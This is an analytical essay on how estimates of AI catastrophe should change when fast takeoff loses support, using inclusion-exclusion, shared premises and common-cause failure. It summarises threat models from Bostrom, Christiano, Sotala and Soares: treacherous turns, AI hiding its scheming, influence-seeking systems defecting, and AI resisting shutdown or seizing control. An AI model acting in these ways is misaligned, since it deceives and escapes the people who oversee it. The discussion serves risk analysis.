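# Updating the probability of an AI catastrophe when one of several routes to it loses support

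## The risk case with several routes, and the weakening of the fast one

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have described several ways it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In the best-known scenario, a single system leaps far past human ability within days or months and takes power before anyone can react. In slower scenarios, people hand work and decisions to AI systems over many years, until they can no longer take them back. Most of these scenarios share the assumption that AI systems have misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what their developers or users intended. Many also assume competitive pressure, meaning incentives that push firms or states to deploy AI sooner, or give it more authority, than they would if they could coordinate.

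Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent, partly because they expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable too quickly for society to react. Later they come to doubt this and lean towards a gradual takeoff, in which the same change takes years and AI is already changing the economy along the way. (They may be wrong. The research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, still expects change too quick for slow trial and error.) What should the 30 percent become?

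Someone who moves probability from one scenario to another may need different precautions, even if their total probability of catastrophe barely changes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about the different ways AI could go wrong, points out that a remedy for one scenario may aggravate another. Restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties helps against some dangers, but anyone who worries about concentration of power will want the opposite.

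### Routes, premises and odds

A disjunctive case for risk has the form "A or B or C", where any one of the three would be enough. A conjunctive case needs several things to be true together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the form of a case limits the probability it can produce. Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk is conjunctive and all six of its conditions must hold, so its total can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. Nate Soares's model is disjunctive, so its total is at least the probability of the most likely route. The disjunctive model unsurprisingly comes with the higher estimate. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the probability of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) within current lifetimes at over 90 percent.

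Real arguments mix the two forms. For example, disaster might follow if A and B both hold, or if C does. Most cases for AI risk join several stories with "or" and join the claims within each story with "and". A few terms help to distinguish these two levels.

- A *route* is a set of premises that together would suffice for catastrophe, and its probability is the probability that all of them hold. Example: AI systems have misaligned goals, takeoff is fast, and nobody manages to stop the leading system.
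- A *shared premise* is one that two or more routes need. Misaligned goals figure in the sudden story and in most of the slow ones.
- A *route-specific premise* is one that only one route needs, as sudden takeover needs fast takeoff.
- *Total risk* is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe. In the example above it is the 30 percent.
- A *credence* is the probability that a particular person gives to a claim, say 50 percent for fast takeoff.
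- A *likelihood ratio* is how probable some evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. It multiplies the odds of the claim. If a finding is half as probable with fast takeoff as without it, the ratio is 1/2, odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 2, and a credence of 50 percent falls to about 33.

### What the jump did in Bostrom's argument

The fullest statement of the fast route is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, outlined the argument roughly as follows in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). At some point developers build a system about as capable as a person. Very soon afterwards they have one far more capable than any person or any other AI, because they can run the first system on much more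 hardware, or because it improves its own code and gets better at improving it. The new system pursues some goal, and most goals that people might give it differ subtly from what they really want. A very competent system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then working at the same institute, examined how much the book's case depends on the sudden jump. He found that the case attributes the danger to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to have the intended goals), assumes a discontinuous jump in capabilities, and concludes that existential catastrophe is likely. On his reading, the jump supports three separate steps toward that conclusion.

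The first is the decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. The system would have to be far ahead of every other AI as well as of humans, and it is hard to see how it could get there if rivals are improving at a similar pace. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the relevant chapter led by Grace (2014), one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that an AI need not outproduce everyone, since it could steal, or target a well-chosen part of the economy such as the armed forces.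 Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force, at least if they had seen its dominance coming, so theft would also depend on a rapid and unexpected jump. He agreed with Bostrom if change were very fast, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The second step is that people cannot solve alignment by trial and error. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if a system goes from harmless to dominant in one move, people may not get another chance after the first serious failure. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes this argument, contrasts this with spaceflight, where a failed landing means losing a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars before trying again.

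The third is the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. This seems to require a jump in capabilities. A newsletter summary in the comments on Adamczewski's essay explains that if capabilities rose smoothly, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, or not even manage to hide their goals.

These three steps depend on the jump to different degrees. One system's strategic advantage over all others does seem to require it, but it is less clear that the other two steps do. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement) suggests that they could hold without a jump, because several generations of AI might scheme with no chance of success until the first generation that could succeed acted. Behaviour would then change suddenly even though capability rose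 smoothly. More generally, *Continuity Assumptions* notes that continuity along one dimension does not entail continuity along another. By contrast, Garfinkel argues in the interview with Lempel and colleagues that if many advanced systems are at work throughout the economy, smaller failures should have exposed any fundamental safety problem well before the stakes become existential. The disagreement is over whether a system too weak to succeed would reveal its scheming, and smooth growth in capability does not settle this.

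### The slower routes

Adamczewski's larger point was that people making newer arguments had dropped one or more of the book's three features without acknowledging it. Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump and kept the alignment problem. Others dropped the alignment problem and wrote about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought the dangers in this second group were rarely existential, and he found Christiano and Grace noncommittal on whether theirs were. If the 30 percent was a probability of extinction or permanent loss of control, a route to a milder outcome cannot make up for the probability lost from the fast route.

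The slower routes got their best-known statement from Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, which has two parts. The first starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not: reducing reported crimes against preventing crime, or persuading someone against helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well on the easy kind. Machine learning makes trial and error enormously more powerful, so the measurable goals pull ahead, and a police force that optimises for people's sense of security ends up manufacturing a false one. For a while people notice and patch the measures. Eventually the system grows too complicated for human reasoning to patch, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. States that put on the brakes fall behind economically and militarily. (Later versions of this route go by the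 name gradual disempowerment.)

The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and performing well is a good strategy for gaining influence, so training will not reliably weed these systems out. They make themselves useful and look harmless until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because their incentives have changed. This is close to a treacherous turn, but it is spread across a whole economy with no single system in the lead, and it happens abruptly even though the takeoff is gradual.

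Both parts depend on the gap between AI systems and people, and neither requires one AI to be far ahead of all the others. Unlike the fast route, they also require that years of visible trouble fail to produce a fix, so they are not simply the fast route with one premise removed. The newsletter summary raises a doubt about this requirement, which its author then partly answers. Early misalignment might be obvious and still hard to repair, and a system that is "aligned enough" to be useful will stay in use.

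Christiano still thinks takeoff speed matters. He writes that the problems get worse when progress is fast, and that he is "scared even if we have several years". When a reader listed further scenarios in the comments, including one in which idle computing power allows a sudden takeover, he grouped fast takeoff with war and inattention as things that make the basic problem worse. So in one person's estimate, fast takeoff can be a premise of the sudden route and also raise the probability of the slow ones.

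The word "disjunctive" owes much of its use in this debate to Kaj Sotala. Critics had complained that AI risk stories were long chains of events, each of which had to happen. In his 2016 blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala answered that there were several chains and that any one of them could be sufficient. He described three ways for an AI to gain power abruptly. In a hardware overhang, computing power has advanced ahead of software, so a new algorithm immediately has plenty of cheap machines to run on. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware on which they think faster still. In an intelligence explosion, they design more intelligent successors. His fourth way is a gradual shift of power, driven by the savings from replacing workers. Fast takeoff is therefore itself a disjunction, and someone who rejects the intelligence explosion still has to consider the other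 two fast routes. Sotala also stressed that the four routes can be combined, since an AI could accumulate power slowly and then find a way to gain more abruptly.

His 2018 book chapter took the idea further. In his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala describes each scenario as a combination of answers to four questions: where an AI's capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, how many AIs there are, and how strong one must be before it turns on people. An AI might lack general superintelligence and still have one crucial capability, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might not need to escape, because its owners might release it for economic or competitive reasons, or keep it as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to overrule.

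The table compares these scenarios with the sudden takeover. The entries are one interpretation of what each scenario requires, and some are debatable.

| Route | Misaligned goals | Competitive pressure | Fast takeoff | What it needs that sudden takeover does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Bostrom) | Needed | Helps | Needed | |
| Getting what you measure (Christiano) | Needed, as crude proxies | Needed | Makes it worse | People fail to correct the proxies in time |
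| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano) | Needed | Helps | Makes it worse | Society depends on systems that can fail together |
| Gradual takeover (Sotala) | Needed | Needed | Not needed | People keep handing over functions though they know the risk |
| Wars of desperate AIs (Sotala) | Needed | Helps | Not needed | Several AIs each expect to lose out by waiting |
| Corporate adviser in control (Sotala) | Needed | Helps | Not needed | A firm grows too powerful for society to stop |

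The entries in the second column differ more than they appear to. A system that chases a crude proxy and a system that hides its aims while it gathers influence both have misaligned goals, but a finding that AI systems rarely deceive their overseers would make the second much less likely and barely affect the first. The disasters also differ in scale. Sotala counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, and in the wars of the desperate AIs, society eventually contains the rogue systems after terrible damage. He adds that such a disaster could leave institutions too weak to handle the next one.

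### Two simple answers

If a fast takeoff is one of several factors that each add to the danger, removing it ought to reduce the risk a little, even though other routes remain. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that each factor he discussed makes the situation a little worse, and that one could cut almost any of them and still have some risk left. The second remark, like Sotala's warning that it is not enough to block a single pathway, encourages the reply to the person at 30 percent that nothing changes, but it supports only the weaker claim that some risk remains.

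The opposite reply is that the main argument has failed, so the risk is small. Garfinkel's interview gives this some backing. He said that the classic argument was the detailed one and that he had come to doubt parts of it. The newer arguments often came down to a couple of recent blog posts, and if the whole case rested on those, he would not be comfortable urging people to put millions of dollars or their careers into it. But he still wanted the field to grow, and he was judging how well people had argued for the slower routes, not how probable those routes are. Also, some people took the fast route seriously without thinking it likely. One commenter on Adamczewski's essay had the impression that many of them gave a discontinuity less than even odds, perhaps much less, and thought it worth preparing for anyway. When the fast route loses support, people who already gave it a low probability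 have less to subtract from their estimate of the total risk.

The first answer leaves the estimate at 30 percent, and the second lowers it to perhaps 2 or 3 percent. Either could be about right, depending on what the person's original estimate was based on. If almost all of it came from sudden takeover, little remains once they drop fast takeoff. Someone who thought the slower routes would very probably lead to catastrophe anyway should barely change their estimate.

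## The probability of a disjunction whose routes share premises

Two people can agree that sudden takeover and gradual loss of control each have a 20 percent chance, and still disagree by a factor of two about the total. This happens when they disagree about how likely it is that both routes would lead to catastrophe.

Call the routes A and B. Adding their probabilities counts the futures that belong to both routes twice, so the sum needs a correction, which is the rule of inclusion-exclusion:

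P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The overlap, P(A and B), can't be negative or larger than the probability of the less likely route. So the total, P(A or B), is at least the probability of the likelier route and at most the sum of the two (or 1, if the sum is greater than 1). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For two routes at 0.20 each, the total is 0.20 if they always occur together and 0.40 if they never do, so narrowing that range requires knowing something about how the routes are related.

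Two routes overlap in the futures where either would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, although a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. If an AI seizes power in 2031 and people would otherwise have handed over control by 2050, that future belongs to both routes, even though the handover never happens. One can instead count each catastrophe only under the route that causes it. The routes' probabilities can then be added without subtracting the overlap, but the slower route's probability is lower than the probability that all its premises hold.

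### Two routes at 20 percent

Suppose both routes need misaligned goals, and let s be the probability of that shared premise. Given misaligned goals, the rest of route A holds with probability a and the rest of route B with probability b. Suppose also that these remaining premises are independent once misaligned goals are given, so that learning about one route's remaining premises would not change the odds of the other's. Then P(A) = sa, P(B) = sb and P(A and B) = sab, and inclusion-exclusion gives

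total = sa + sb − sab = s[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If AI systems have misaligned goals, (1 − a)(1 − b) is the chance that neither route leads to catastrophe, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one does. Multiplying by s accounts for the possibility that the goals are not misaligned. With s = 0.4 and a = b = 0.5, each route has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the total is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

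The table compares this with three other relations between the routes. Each route has probability 0.20 throughout.

| How the routes are related | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One contained in the other | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shared premise (s = 0.4, a = b = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Independent | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.40 |

When one route is contained in the other, every future in the first is also in the second. Since the two are equally likely here, they cover the same futures, and the second adds nothing to the total probability. Christiano's slow routes can overlap with sudden takeover, because he thinks fast progress makes them worse. Slow and sudden routes would be mutually exclusive if the slow ones required gradual takeoff, because takeoff can't be both fast and gradual.

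The shared-premise formula covers most of the range between these cases. If each route has a probability of 0.20, the overlap is 0.04/s and the total is 0.40 − 0.04/s. At s = 0.2, the shared premise is the only uncertain one, so the routes coincide and the total is 0.20. At s = 1, the shared premise is certain, so the routes are independent and the total is 0.36. The total never reaches 0.40, which would require one route to make the other less likely.

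If the routes are independent, the total probability is closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, and the smaller the probabilities, the closer it gets to the top. Two independent routes at 1 percent each give a total of 1.99 percent, against a maximum of 2 percent. So someone who assumes independence, perhaps because they don't know how the routes are related, is choosing a value in the upper part of the range rather than a neutral middle value.

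### Correlation and the ceiling

In the table, the total falls as the routes become more positively correlated, because humanity can lose control of its future only once, and a future with two sufficient routes is no worse in this respect than a future with one. This can seem backwards because people usually worry about correlated risks, as insurers do, since two burned houses cost them twice as much as one. In the shared-premise example, B has a 50 percent chance in the futures where A would succeed, up from 20 percent overall. The two routes therefore overlap more often, so fewer futures contain at least one of them, and in 60 percent of all futures neither route is open.

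This depends on holding the routes' own probabilities fixed. If someone becomes more confident that AI systems will have misaligned goals, say 0.6 instead of 0.4, and leaves a and b at 0.5, then each route rises to 0.30 and the total to 0.45. They rise because the premise the routes share has become more likely. Correlation between the risks is therefore not by itself a reason to raise or lower the total.

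However many routes are added, the total also stays below s, the probability of the shared premise, because no route on the list works without that premise. If there are n routes, each with probability a once the premise holds, and their remaining premises are again independent, the total is s[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]. The next table keeps every route at 0.20 and increases n.

| Number of routes | Total with a shared premise (s = 0.4, a = 0.5) | Total if independent |
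|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 10 | just under 0.40 | 0.89 |

A list of ten routes to catastrophe should be much more alarming than a list of two if the routes are independent. But if they all require misaligned goals, the last eight add less than ten percentage points to the total probability, and someone who wants to know whether that total is 40 percent or 80 percent should spend their time on the shared premise.

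The ceiling applies only to routes that need the premise. Terrorists who use an obedient AI to make a weapon don't need it to have misaligned goals. If that route has a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, the ceiling rises from 40 to 43 percent. But it may well not be independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four pathways: misaligned autonomous systems, human misuse, failures inside organisations, and competitive deployment. Only the first involves misaligned goals, but all four depend on the capability of the systems, their access to the outside world and the weakness of safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the pathways as neither exclusive nor independent, and give no total because that would require an explicit account of the overlap. They also warn against multiplying all the factors together, because a single zero would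 make the result zero even where harm could occur without that factor. The same caution applies to s, because if misaligned goals make a route more likely but aren't necessary for it, that route can push the total above the ceiling.

When the routes share a premise S, "(S and A) or (S and B)" is the same claim as "S and (A or B)", so it has the same probability written either way. The first form looks like two arguments for catastrophe, while the second looks like one argument whose last step can be either A or B.

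### A published model with the same structure

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) use four numbers to calculate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They consider transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans.

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period.
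- p2 is the probability that, once it has arrived, it takes over the important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
- p3 is the probability that, after such a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p4 is the probability that an AI whose goals are good at first is non-corrigible, meaning here that it fails to correct them when circumstances change or it learns more.

There are two paths to doom. In one, the AI is misaligned from the start. In the other, it starts out aligned but something goes wrong later, such as a build-up of lethal side effects that nobody foresaw, and it does not adjust. Growiec and Prettner add the two:

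p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4 = p1p2[p3 + (1 − p3)p4]

The square bracket equals 1 − (1 − p3)(1 − p4), so this is the shared-premise formula with s = p1p2, a = p3 and b = p4. The factor (1 − p3) limits the second path to futures in which the first has not already happened, so each catastrophe is credited to only one route and there is no overlap to subtract.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four numbers, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known guesses about the total. They stress that the values are illustrative. Some of these sets are below, with the ceiling p1p2 added.

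| Their label | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Ceiling | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 63% | 48% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 19% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.38% |

The agnostic who assigns 0.5 to everything and the person who trusts Grok end up only four points apart, but for different reasons. The agnostic is at three quarters of the ceiling, so discovering more ways for a takeover to go wrong could add at most about 6 points. The other person expects a takeover and expects it to go well. If they came to doubt that it would go well, their total could rise from 15 percent to nearly 80.

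Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect a takeover. People may hand over decisions to avoid losing to competitors who do so, or the AI may seize control to protect its goals and gather resources. p2 covers both the gradual and the sudden story, so the model's two paths do not correspond to gradual and fast takeoff. Someone who changed their mind about takeoff speed would have to split p2 before using the model. The model also leaves out risk from AI without a takeover, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk.

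### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long faced a version of this problem. They install two sensors so that the system stays safe if one fails, but a single fault can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that read through the same pipe connection. Neither sensor detects high pressure if solids plug the connection or if someone miscalibrates both sensors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a form of positive dependence, which means the probability that both sensors are down is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

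The simplest widely used way to calculate it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and in this model a shared cause always disables every component. Let λ be the rate of failures that go unnoticed until the next test, and τ the time between tests. If the system works as long as one of its two sensors does, the average probability that it is out of action is approximately

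[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

where the first term is for separate failures and the second for shared ones.

If λτ = 0.02, each sensor has about a 2 percent chance of failing between tests and is out of action about 1 percent of the time, since on average a failure occurs halfway between tests. With two fully independent sensors, the formula gives 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,500. If β is 5 percent, which is within the 1 to 10 percent range that a standard industry checklist produces for sensors, separate failures contribute 0.00012 and shared ones 0.0005, for a total of 0.00062, or about 1 in 1,600. The 5 percent of failures that have a shared cause account for four fifths of the risk. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared term would stay at 0.0005.

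A shared cause can disable some components and spare others, so assuming that it disables all of them is crude. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use the alpha-factor or Multiple Greek Letter models, which allow for both cases.

Dependence raises the risk in the sensor example but lowers the total across routes. The sensor system fails only if both sensors fail, so the risk is at least the probability of a shared cause that disables both. Catastrophe needs only one route, so if every route relies on the same premise, the total can't exceed the probability of that premise. A typical case for AI risk contains both kinds of connection. Within a single route, evaluations, monitoring and shutdown procedures might all have to fail, and Sienicki and Sienicki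 point out that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same institutions or infrastructure. Someone who treats everything as independent will put each route too low, because they multiply the failure probabilities of safeguards that tend to fail together. When they combine the routes, they will put the total too high for the route probabilities they started with. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

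### Soares's many ways to fail

Soares's argument for a probability of ruin above 90 percent is the best-known disjunctive one. In his 2022 post, he lists three groups of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Each disjunct is a failure of one of these things, rather than a route like sudden takeover or gradual loss of control.

- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. There must be some way to use early AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, a leading organisation must know and accept it, that organisation must have enough time, and governments must not get in the way.
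- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough. They must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an actual AGI to study.
- The organisation that gets there has to behave well. It must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under heavy pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

If each of the three groups had an independent 50 percent chance of going right, humanity would survive with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and the probability of ruin would be 87.5 percent. For ruin to exceed 90 percent, the chance for each group would need to be below about 46 percent. A very high probability of ruin can therefore come from fairly moderate doubts about each group.

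Soares has criticised what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities as if the stages were independent. He asks whether he has done the same thing to survival. He agrees that the items on his list are correlated, mainly because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. So a longer list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19.

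Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of the three groups goes right with probability 0.95, and that otherwise each goes right with probability 0.2. Each group still has a 50 percent chance overall, but all three go right with probability 0.4 × 0.95³ + 0.6 × 0.2³, or about 35 percent. The probability of ruin is therefore about 65 percent, compared with 87.5 percent if the groups were independent. With ten such conditions instead of three, it would be 76 percent, compared with 99.9 percent under independence. Soares's estimate of more than 90 percent therefore rests mainly on his confidence that humanity will not become much more competent about AGI, and the length of his list matters less than it seems to. Soares says much the same when he names this competence as the one variable that could overturn his whole argument.

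Every item on the list also depends on a shared set of premises. A leak or a fake alignment solution is fatal only if someone builds AGI, if it has misaligned goals by default, and if a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Soares acknowledges that his list takes for granted that there is an alignment problem to face under time pressure, and he mentions that people might avoid it by, for example, emulating human brains first. One commenter complained that the post treats the success of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating this as a premise, and that it equates misalignment with existential risk, although an AI could do things people don't want without killing everyone.

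This is a fair complaint, and it matters because of the ceiling. Someone who gives 50 percent to the claim that an early misaligned AGI would win can't put ruin by these failures above 50 percent, even if they accept every item on the list. For Soares to put it above 90 percent, he has to be more than 90 percent confident that all the shared premises are true.

The missing premise does appear in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. The post's first reason is that AGI capable of science and engineering is likely to vastly outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". In this version, something close to fast takeoff is a premise of the whole argument, so doubts about it affect every item on Soares's list.

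The claim in a reply to the complaint under Soares's own post is weaker: at least one early AGI system would be able to defeat humanity. The supporting arguments are that evolution never selected human brains for science, that existing hardware is probably already more than enough to run AGI, and that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of practice against itself. "Early" includes anything built within five years of the first systems that could do all the work of human engineers in some hard science, and five years is long enough for what many people would call a gradual takeoff. Someone who gives up on a sudden jump can therefore still accept this version of the premise, which would leave the ceiling on Soares's argument roughly where it was.

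## What the total loses when one route is ruled out

The simplest kind of evidence counts against fast takeoff and leaves everything else unchanged, including the probabilities of misaligned goals and of a gradual loss of control. (Evidence about takeoff can also change the probability of misaligned goals, which makes the calculation harder.) Suppose such evidence rules out sudden takeover, route A, altogether. The obvious response is to subtract route A's probability, 0.20, from the total.

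That usually subtracts too much. Some of the futures in which A would have succeeded also belong to route B, the gradual loss of control, and in those futures the catastrophe still happens, but later and in a different way. The total loses only A's *exclusive share*, which is the probability that A would lead to catastrophe and no other route would. With two routes, the total drops from P(A or B) to P(B), so

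fall = P(A or B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A and B) = P(A and not B)

Here are the four relations between the routes again, with each route at 0.20 to begin with.

| How the routes are related | Total before | Total without A | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contained in the other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Shared premise (s = 0.4, a = b = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mutually exclusive | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

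Every total ends at 0.20, because B is the only route left and its probability hasn't changed. Four people who disagreed about how the routes are related now agree on the total, but one halved their estimate to reach it and another didn't change theirs.

The last row assumes that every future in which A would have led to catastrophe is now safe. This is hard to believe if the routes exclude each other because one needs fast takeoff and the other needs gradual takeoff. Ruling out fast takeoff would then make gradual takeoff more likely, and the probability of B would rise above 0.20. If A and B cover the same futures, as in the first row, evidence that A won't lead to catastrophe would normally lower the probability of B too. That probability stays the same only if A was ruled out because of something that A needs and B doesn't.

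### Evidence that weakens a route

Evidence about takeoff speed will more often lower someone's credence in fast takeoff than bring it to zero. The shared-premise formula from the previous section can be rearranged to show what happens then:

total = sb + s(1 − b)a

The term sb is the probability of route B. The other term is A's exclusive share: the goals are misaligned, the rest of B fails to hold, and the rest of A holds. Only this term contains a, so

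fall in the total = s(1 − b) × fall in a

Suppose a finding is a quarter as likely with fast takeoff as without it, and that fast takeoff is the only uncertain premise in route A besides misaligned goals. The likelihood ratio of 1/4 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1 to 4, so a falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The total falls by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, from 0.30 to 0.24. Route A's probability falls by twice as much, from 0.20 to 0.08.

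A second, independent finding of the same strength would lower the odds to 1 to 16 and a to about 0.06, but the total would fall only to 0.21. No amount of evidence of this kind can bring the total below the 0.20 that B contributes.

How much the total falls depends heavily on b, the probability that the rest of the gradual route holds if AI systems have misaligned goals. If b is 0.9, the first finding lowers the total from 0.38 to 0.37, but if b is 0.1, it lowers the total from 0.22 to 0.11. So one person should barely change their estimate and another should halve it, even if they agree about misaligned goals, takeoff and the strength of the new evidence, because they disagree about b.

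The result also depends on which claim the likelihood ratio applies to. Sudden takeover requires more than fast takeoff. For example, nobody must manage to stop the leading system. Someone could arrive at a = 0.5 by giving fast takeoff 80 percent and the remaining premises 62.5 percent. The same finding lowers their odds on fast takeoff from 4:1 to 1:1, so their credence in it falls to 50 percent, a falls to about 0.31, and their total falls from 0.30 to 0.26. Applying the ratio directly to a would overstate the fall, because the finding is not evidence about whether people could stop such a system.

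The factor (1 − b) is the chance of avoiding the other route, given misaligned goals. People seem to give this kind of factor too little weight. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports that participants asked to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks to humanity's survival spread the money too evenly, and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

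In a forum post about the study, Elga gives an example in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 percent to 9 helps more than raising the 40 percent to 80, because the chance of surviving both is the product of the two chances, and 0.09 × 0.40 is more than 0.04 × 0.80. Doubling the chance of surviving the milder catastrophe does little good when the other will almost certainly kill everyone.

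A commenter on the post objected that real risks are much smaller than this, and that one can add up the reductions when risks are small. Elga agreed that the effect is modest in that case. With survival probabilities of 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement to the lower one is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement to the higher one.

But small probabilities make the overlap negligible only if the routes are independent. Suppose both routes require misaligned goals, which have a probability of only 2 percent, and a and b are still 0.5. Each route then has a 1 percent chance. Ruling out A lowers the total by 0.5 points, from 1.5 to 1 percent. If the routes were independent, it would lower the total by 0.99 points. The drop is smaller here because the shared premise concentrates both routes in the same futures.

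### Adding more routes

Suppose there are n routes that all need misaligned goals, with their remaining premises independent as before. Each route's exclusive share is then

s × a × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

because the goals have to be misaligned, that route has to succeed and each of the other n − 1 has to fail. With s = 0.4 and a = 0.5, every added route halves the exclusive share of each of the others.

| Number of routes | Total | Exclusive share of each route | Total if s is halved |
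|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.1875 |

Someone with four routes can give up any one of them and lose only a fifteenth of the total. But halving s halves the total in every row, so doubts about misaligned goals reduce it by the same proportion as they would for someone with a single route. Adding routes therefore makes a case for AI risk more robust to an objection to fast takeoff, because the slow routes remain, but not to the objection that training produces systems with roughly the goals their developers wanted, because every route assumes it doesn't.

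The small exclusive shares can understate how much the total falls when several routes are ruled out. If unrelated pieces of evidence rule out the four routes one after another, the total falls by 0.025, then 0.05, then 0.10 and finally 0.20. Each loss is twice the one before, because fewer routes are left to cover the same futures. The small effect of the first refutation is therefore no reason to expect later ones to matter little, since the third loss is already four times the first.

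One finding can also remove several routes at once. Someone might count Sotala's three ways to get a fast takeoff as three routes. Evidence that takeoff will be gradual, whatever the reason, counts against all three. The total then loses the probability of every future that only these three routes cover, including futures that two or three of them share. Adding up their exclusive shares leaves out the shared futures and so understates the fall. It is better here to treat everything that needs fast takeoff as one route.

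### Bernoulli and smallpox

Statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. Someone spared one cause of death can still die of another, so eliminating a cause saves fewer people than it used to kill. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked out an early example in 1760, in a memoir available in English as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He wanted to encourage inoculation, which then meant deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox to make them immune, so he calculated what a country would gain if nobody died of the disease.

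Bernoulli started with 1,300 newborn children and a table by the astronomer Edmund Halley that gave the number still alive at each age. He assumed that each year smallpox attacks one in eight of those who haven't had it, and kills one in eight of those it attacks. On these assumptions, smallpox kills 98.3 of the 1,300 by age 24.

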